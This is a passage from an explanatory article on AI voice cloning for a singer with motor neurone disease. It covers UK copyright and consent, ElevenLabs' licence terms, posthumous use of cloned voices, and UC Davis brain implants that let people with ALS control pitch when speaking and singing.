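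That person could be Darling, who wanted the song and supplied the lyrics, or Darling and Cave together. ElevenLabs could also make a claim because it built the system. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court decided that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. But Darling contributed much more to his song than a player does to a picture of a pool table, and ElevenLabs's terms leave the rights in the output with the user anyway. In practice, the main uncertainty is between Darling and Cave, who could remove it with a short written agreement.

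The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024, included an option to abolish this protection for computer-generated works, so anyone relying on the rule should check that it is still in force.

The Act also gives rights to performers, but it defines a performance as a live one given by individuals. Cocking and Ma clearly gave one in February. Darling's vocal was a recording that software had produced, so it is misleading to say he sang live, and he probably has no performer's rights in the vocal.

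UK law gives people little direct protection against voice imitation. Copyright would stop a stranger from copying one of Darling's recordings without permission, but it doesn't cover the sound of his voice, and an impressionist could legally learn to sing like him. English courts recognise no general right to control one's own voice or image. Celebrities who object to a false endorsement usually sue for "passing off". They have to show that they have a commercially valuable reputation, that the defendant misled the public, and that this caused damage. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 over a doctored photograph, and Rihanna won another over a T-shirt, but a folk singer known mainly in Bristol would find it harder to prove that kind of reputation.

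Data protection law may be more useful to him. A recording of an identifiable living person is personal data, so a company that clones someone's voice without their knowledge needs a lawful reason to process the recording, and the person can object or ask the company to delete it. The 2024 consultation also asked whether the UK should create a new right against digital imitations. Parliament has not yet created one, so people whose voices are cloned must rely on laws written for other purposes.

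### Consent from someone who can't speak

Voice-cloning companies often check for consent by asking the user to read a random sentence aloud, then comparing the reading with the uploaded recordings. Most people in the Impact Program, including Darling, would fail this check because any speech they have left no longer matches their old recordings.

ElevenLabs relies heavily on users' promises. Its terms let users upload their own voice or one that they are "authorized to share", and users must confirm that they have the necessary rights. On the Scott-Morgan Foundation's form, applicants also declare that they have ALS or look after someone who does. This helps the charity direct free licences to the right people, but it doesn't prove that the voice in an old recording is the patient's. A carer could also make the declaration truthfully without asking whether the patient wants a clone.

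For most people with MND, consent is fairly simple to confirm. Someone who can type with their eyes can agree in writing, and a therapist could watch or film them doing so. Darling took part in the work for weeks and then spoke publicly about the result, so there is no reason to doubt his consent.

Consent is much harder to establish when someone can't communicate reliably, for example after a severe stroke. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to. If those steps fail, whoever makes the decision must act in the person's best interests. Relatives can't assume that the person would want their old voice back, however reasonable that seems, because some people decline voice banking when they are well enough to choose.

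### What happens if the licence or the company ends

ElevenLabs promises participants access for life, while Leibowitz describes licences that last five years. Both can be true if the company always renews the licences. Leibowitz writes that people will not lose their data if a licence expires, but they might still be unable to speak with it. If Darling does have primary lateral sclerosis, he could need his voice for decades and would have to renew his licence several times.

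Charities in the programme have even less security. Under terms from August 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) gives them a 12-month licence that it can end at any time for any reason. These terms apply only to organisations, not to individuals' voices, but they would let the company easily shrink the wider programme if its priorities changed.

Under the UK terms, the company must normally warn users before suspending the service or making changes that seriously harm them. Users can then leave and get a refund of any money they paid in advance, but this doesn't help someone who paid nothing. The 2024 version also required the company to have a good-faith reason for removing content and to restore access if the user showed that a suspension was unjustified. The 2025 version dropped both requirements and allows the company to remove content for any reason and without notice.

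Users elsewhere have even weaker rights. The October 2026 terms for the rest of the world allow ElevenLabs to end any service at any time without notice or liability (ElevenLabs, 2026). They limit compensation for any other liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater.

The same terms make users responsible for exporting anything they want to keep. They can save their original recordings and generated audio, but not the company's models, which a clone needs to produce new audio. If ElevenLabs shut down, Darling could still play his finished songs, but his everyday speaking voice would be limited to phrases he had already downloaded.

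Darling could probably rebuild the clone elsewhere. Other services accept old recordings, and anyone with a suitable computer can run open models such as F5-TTS. The new clone would sound a little different, and might be better, since the technology is improving quickly. The source material can't be replaced, so anyone who makes a clone should keep their own copies of the original recordings and any cleaned-up vocal stems, ideally in more than one place. Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say*, a third-party summary, reports that the company deletes raw voice recordings after three years of inactivity but keeps the models it has made from them.

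### Who can use the voice after death

The American actor Eric Dane, who had ALS, recreated his voice with ElevenLabs' software shortly before he died. In ElevenLabs' *Honoring Eric Dane's Legacy at SXSW*, his widow, Rebecca Gayheart Dane, says he was moved by the result and by knowing that their daughters would always be able to hear him. The company says it is considering a film about him as part of the series in which people narrate their own stories with AI voices, but doesn't say whether the film would use his recreated voice.

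Unlike a recording, a voice clone can say things the person never said. The choir's version of "Stay Another Day" is a finished piece that Malinga took part in, and her family can keep playing it. A clone could read a bedtime story to a grandchild, which some families might want and others might find unbearable. Relatives within the same family could easily disagree.

ElevenLabs' terms for the UK and for the rest of the world contain no clause about a user's death. They forbid users to share account details, so a widow who logged in to her husband's account to hear his voice would apparently be breaking the rules. If nobody logged in, ElevenLabs could eventually delete the original recordings under the three-year limit that Terms.Law describes. The company's own licence to use the voice is permanent.

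UK law also leaves much of this open. Data protection rights end at death. Copyright in lyrics and recordings passes to the heirs, but they can't inherit the voice itself because it isn't property. A claim for passing off would depend on whether the person's reputation still had commercial value.

People who clone their voices can settle some of this in advance by writing down who may use the clone, for what purposes and for how long, and whether anyone may make it say or sing new words. They should also give copies of the recordings to whoever they allow to use the clone. A musician has more to decide than most people, because others may be tempted to use the clone to finish a song. Darling's bandmates, for example, could one day have his lyrics and a model that can sing them, but be unable to ask him whether the tune was right.

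## Brain implants that let people with ALS control pitch

Darling and Cave finished the vocal for the London performance in advance, so Darling couldn't change any notes during the song. Researchers at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) are working on another way to sing after voice loss, in which the person controls the sound while making it. They use a brain-computer interface, which records brain activity and turns it into output such as text, speech or cursor movement. In 2025 they reported that a man with ALS had sung short melodies this way, and in November 2026 they reported that a trained singer with ALS had produced a musical scale.

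### Why most speech implants can't sing

UC Davis Health (2026) names the participant as Casey Harrell. When he joined the BrainGate2 clinical trial in 2023, he was 45 and paralysed, and his speech was very hard to understand.

Speech implants had improved quickly by then. According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use*, the first one to work in a person with paralysed speech appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words. In August 2023 a woman with ALS gained a vocabulary of 125,000 words, though her system got about a quarter of words wrong. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that Harrell's first system, with a vocabulary of the same size, got 97.5% of words right.

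That system turned his brain activity into text. Such software first estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting, then uses a language model to find the most likely words. If the signals fit both "a cup of tea" and "a cup of key", the language model picks "tea". This makes the output much more accurate, but it takes time, and text contains no pitch. In their review of the field, *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) note that most speech implants are designed to produce the right words and often produce a flat voice even when they succeed. The usual score, the percentage of words wrong, doesn't measure flatness.

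Some earlier systems that produced sound took up to three seconds to respond, which is five beats of a song at 100 beats a minute. Sergey Stavisky of UC Davis told ZME Science that "you can't sing" with a delay like that.

### How the UC Davis voice decoder works

Harrell's surgeon implanted four arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the speech muscles. The electrodes are 1.5 mm long and pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons. ALS destroys neurons that carry commands out of this region, but enough others survive to produce a usable signal when Harrell tries to speak.

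He has to try to move his lips, tongue and larynx as he did before the illness, because just imagining speech produces weaker and more variable signals.

Software reads the signals every 10 milliseconds. For each electrode, it measures how often the signal crosses a threshold, which roughly counts the pulses from nearby neurons, and how strong the signal is in the frequency range where such pulses occur. With 256 electrodes, that gives 512 numbers, x. The decoder converts them into a short list of numbers, y, that describes the sound he is trying to make. The simplest decoder that Khajehnejad and colleagues describe does this with

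y = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. If y contained 20 numbers, W would contain 20 × 512 = 10,240 weights. The UC Davis team used a deep neural network instead, which can learn more complicated relationships. Another program then generates the audio. The team trained the synthetic voice on interviews that Harrell had given before he became ill, so it resembles his earlier voice, as a voice clone does.

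Training the decoder was difficult because Harrell couldn't produce clear speech for it to learn from. According to UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS ‘speak’ in real time*, the researchers showed him sentences on a screen and asked him to try to say them. They knew from the sentences which sounds he was trying to make, and aligned those sounds with the activity of hundreds of neurons at each moment.

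The decoder doesn't use a dictionary, so Harrell could also say "aah", "hmm" and made-up words. It mostly stayed quiet when he coughed or other people were talking, according to *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review.

Scientific American gives the delay as 10 milliseconds, while UC Davis says the sound came out of the speaker after 25 milliseconds. The shorter figure probably covers only the computing, while the longer one includes the audio equipment too. Either delay is short enough for music. Sound takes 25 milliseconds to travel about 8.5 metres, so musicians on opposite sides of a large stage already hear each other with a similar delay. Harrell could also hear his own voice in time to adjust it, which singers need to do to stay in tune.

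### What Harrell could say and sing

The team published these results in Nature as *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025). Listeners understood almost 60% of the words Harrell spoke with the system, compared with 4% without it. In a Nature news article, Christian Herff, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University who wasn't involved, called this "the holy grail" for speech implants.

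It was a big advance, but listeners still missed about two words in five, far more than Harrell's text system got wrong. The voice decoder works without the language model's corrections so that it can be faster, and it can't change a sound once it has played it. Missed words would matter less in a concert than in a conversation, because the audience may already know the lyrics or, as in London, be able to read them on a screen.

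Harrell could raise the pitch of a sentence to make it a question and stress whichever word he chose. In the singing test, he hummed a string of notes at three pitches. UC Davis describes the melodies as short and simple, but doesn't report how often he hit the note he intended. A score would have to be compared with random guessing, which gets a third of the notes right when there are three pitches to choose from. Even a singer who hit 90% of the notes would get through a seven-note melody without a mistake less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

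Three pitches are enough for the nursery rhyme "Hot Cross Buns", but most songs in Darling's old repertoire would need many more. Even so, the three-pitch system was ahead of other work. A team at the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses also built a fast brain-to-speech system, but one of its researchers told Marni Ellery, writing for the university, that decoding features such as tone and pitch was "ongoing work".

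Implants might also let singers control loudness. *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* (2026) reports that in Harrell and a second participant, activity in the same region reflects how loudly they mean to speak. But the researchers used whispering as a quieter condition. The vocal folds don't vibrate in a whisper, so some of the difference in activity may come from speaking in a different way rather than from loudness.

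### Nearly two years of use at home

A musician would need an implant that works outside short research sessions. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harrell used his at home for more than 3,800 hours. But he was using a text decoder, which could read each finished sentence aloud in a copy of his old voice, and he wasn't controlling the pitch of that voice.

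The study is still good evidence that the electrodes can keep working in ordinary life. Harrell used the system on 444 of 653 days, kept a full-time job, and produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. That is well under half the speed of normal conversation, but several times faster than most people can type with their eyes. At that rate, the words took him about 580 hours to say. For much of the remaining time, he was using his computer or the system was on but idle.

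For the first nine months after surgery, a research assistant had to oversee the sessions. Once the trial's rules allowed his carers to set up the equipment themselves, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. The carers needed about 20 minutes to connect it, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours without further help. The software kept recalibrating itself in the background as his brain signals shifted.

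Accuracy was lower in daily life than in tests. When Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, the best decoder got more than 99% of words right. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct straight away. He corrected another 13% himself and rated 26% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if the errors were evenly spread, the software got roughly one word in 17 wrong. Part of the gap arose because the team introduced its most accurate decoder late in the study. Fatigue also affected his results, which could be a problem for anyone singing a whole set.

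Harrell gradually stopped trying to make sounds and began mouthing his words silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In tests with silent speech, the decoder got 96.5% of words right.

One doubt about all such systems is whether the decoder is reading brain activity or copying the participant's voice. Harrell could still make some sounds in the earlier experiments, and vibrations from his voice might have shaken the electrodes or cables. *Data for: An instantaneous voice synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar, Card and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 attempts at speech recorded with a contact microphone behind one ear and a motion sensor behind the other, so that this can be checked. High accuracy with silent speech is independent evidence that his brain activity alone was enough, at least for words. A similar test of pitch, with the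 participant silently attempting a melody, would be worth running.

### A trained singer and a musical scale

*Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times, reports the newest results, which the UC Davis team was taking to a neuroscience conference in Washington. One participant is a 46-year-old man with ALS, probably Harrell. He would be about 48 by now, but the age may date from when the team recorded him. The other, known as T21, is a 58-year-old trained singer who gradually lost her voice to ALS.

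The team reanalysed its data for the man and raised the share of words that listeners could understand to 94%, according to an AI-generated summary published with the article. If the test was the same as in 2025, listeners missed 6 words in 100, down from about 40. But the type of test matters, because people do much better when they choose the right sentence from a short list than when they write down what they hear.

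The reanalysis also uses existing recordings, so the 94% doesn't come from live conversation, whereas the earlier figure of almost 60% came from a voice that Harrell heard as he spoke. With old recordings, researchers can try many versions of a decoder and keep the best one, which can make it look better than it will be on new speech. The user also can't react to the new voice, and Khajehnejad and colleagues explain that people change their brain activity in response to what a decoder produces. Live results could be better, if hearing a clearer voice helps the user control it, or worse, if the signals change in ways the new decoder wasn't trained to handle.

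T21's scale is a clear advance on Harrell's three pitches. An ordinary major scale has eight notes, and two pairs of neighbours are only a semitone apart, the smallest step in most Western music. The system therefore has to produce finer pitch distinctions, whether or not it reads all of them from the brain. T21 may also have been a particularly good participant because, as a trained singer, she had spent years practising pitch control. According to the summary, she cried tears of joy.

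How much she controlled is harder to judge, because the notes of a scale always come in the same order. Software programmed to expect a scale would only need to detect when she moved to the next note, and could then supply the right pitch itself. There is no sign that the team did this, but the possibility should be ruled out first. The team could test for it by asking her for notes in a random order, or by having her sing an unfamiliar tune and measuring how far each note was from its target in cents.

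It is also unclear whether T21 heard the scale as she attempted it or the team produced it from her recorded brain activity afterwards. According to the summary, experts still want real-time tests, which suggests that at least some of the new results came from later processing. They also want fully implantable systems, with no wires passing through the skin.

### Steering a voice or preparing a track

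Implants and prepared vocals currently have almost opposite strengths.

| | UC Davis implant | Darling's AI vocal |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Electrodes in the brain, connected by wires through the skin | None |
| Users | Harrell and T21 are the two reported singers | Darling, and others who have made songs with similar tools |
| Sound quality | Listeners understood almost 60% of words live, and 94% after reanalysis | Good enough for concerts, but nobody has published a listening test |
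| Range of music | Short melodies on three pitches, then a scale | Complete songs |
| Delay | 10 to 25 milliseconds | About six weeks of preparation for the first song |
| Control during the performance | Pitch and timing, with emphasis in speech | None |

Surgery is the biggest obstacle. It can cause bleeding and infection, and wires through the skin leave a lasting route for infection. The signal can also fade over months or years as tissue reacts to the electrodes, the electrodes shift slightly, or some of them fail. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers have tested a wireless version with people living at home. Neither Harrell nor T21 is reported to have sung with one.

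Very few people have implants like these. The 2025 review found 15 studies of electrodes inside the cortex for communication, covering 29 cases, only ten of which involved ALS. The others involved strokes or spinal cord injuries, so none involved primary lateral sclerosis, which Darling may have. US law limits the UC Davis device to research. By contrast, ElevenLabs' programme had helped about 7,000 people by March 2026, though most wanted a voice for talking.

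An implant currently offers very little to someone who wants to release an album. With a prepared vocal, the musician can use any melody the software can produce and reject as many versions as they like before anyone else hears the song. Surgery would be hard to justify for a few rough notes, although someone who needed an implant for everyday speech might be glad to be able to sing as well.

The implant's advantage is that a band could follow the singer instead of a fixed recording. Unlike a prepared vocal, it would also let the singer make mistakes again. The UC Davis team could test fairly soon whether a musician can follow T21, by having her sing a slow tune with an accompanist who doesn't know in advance how long she will hold each note.
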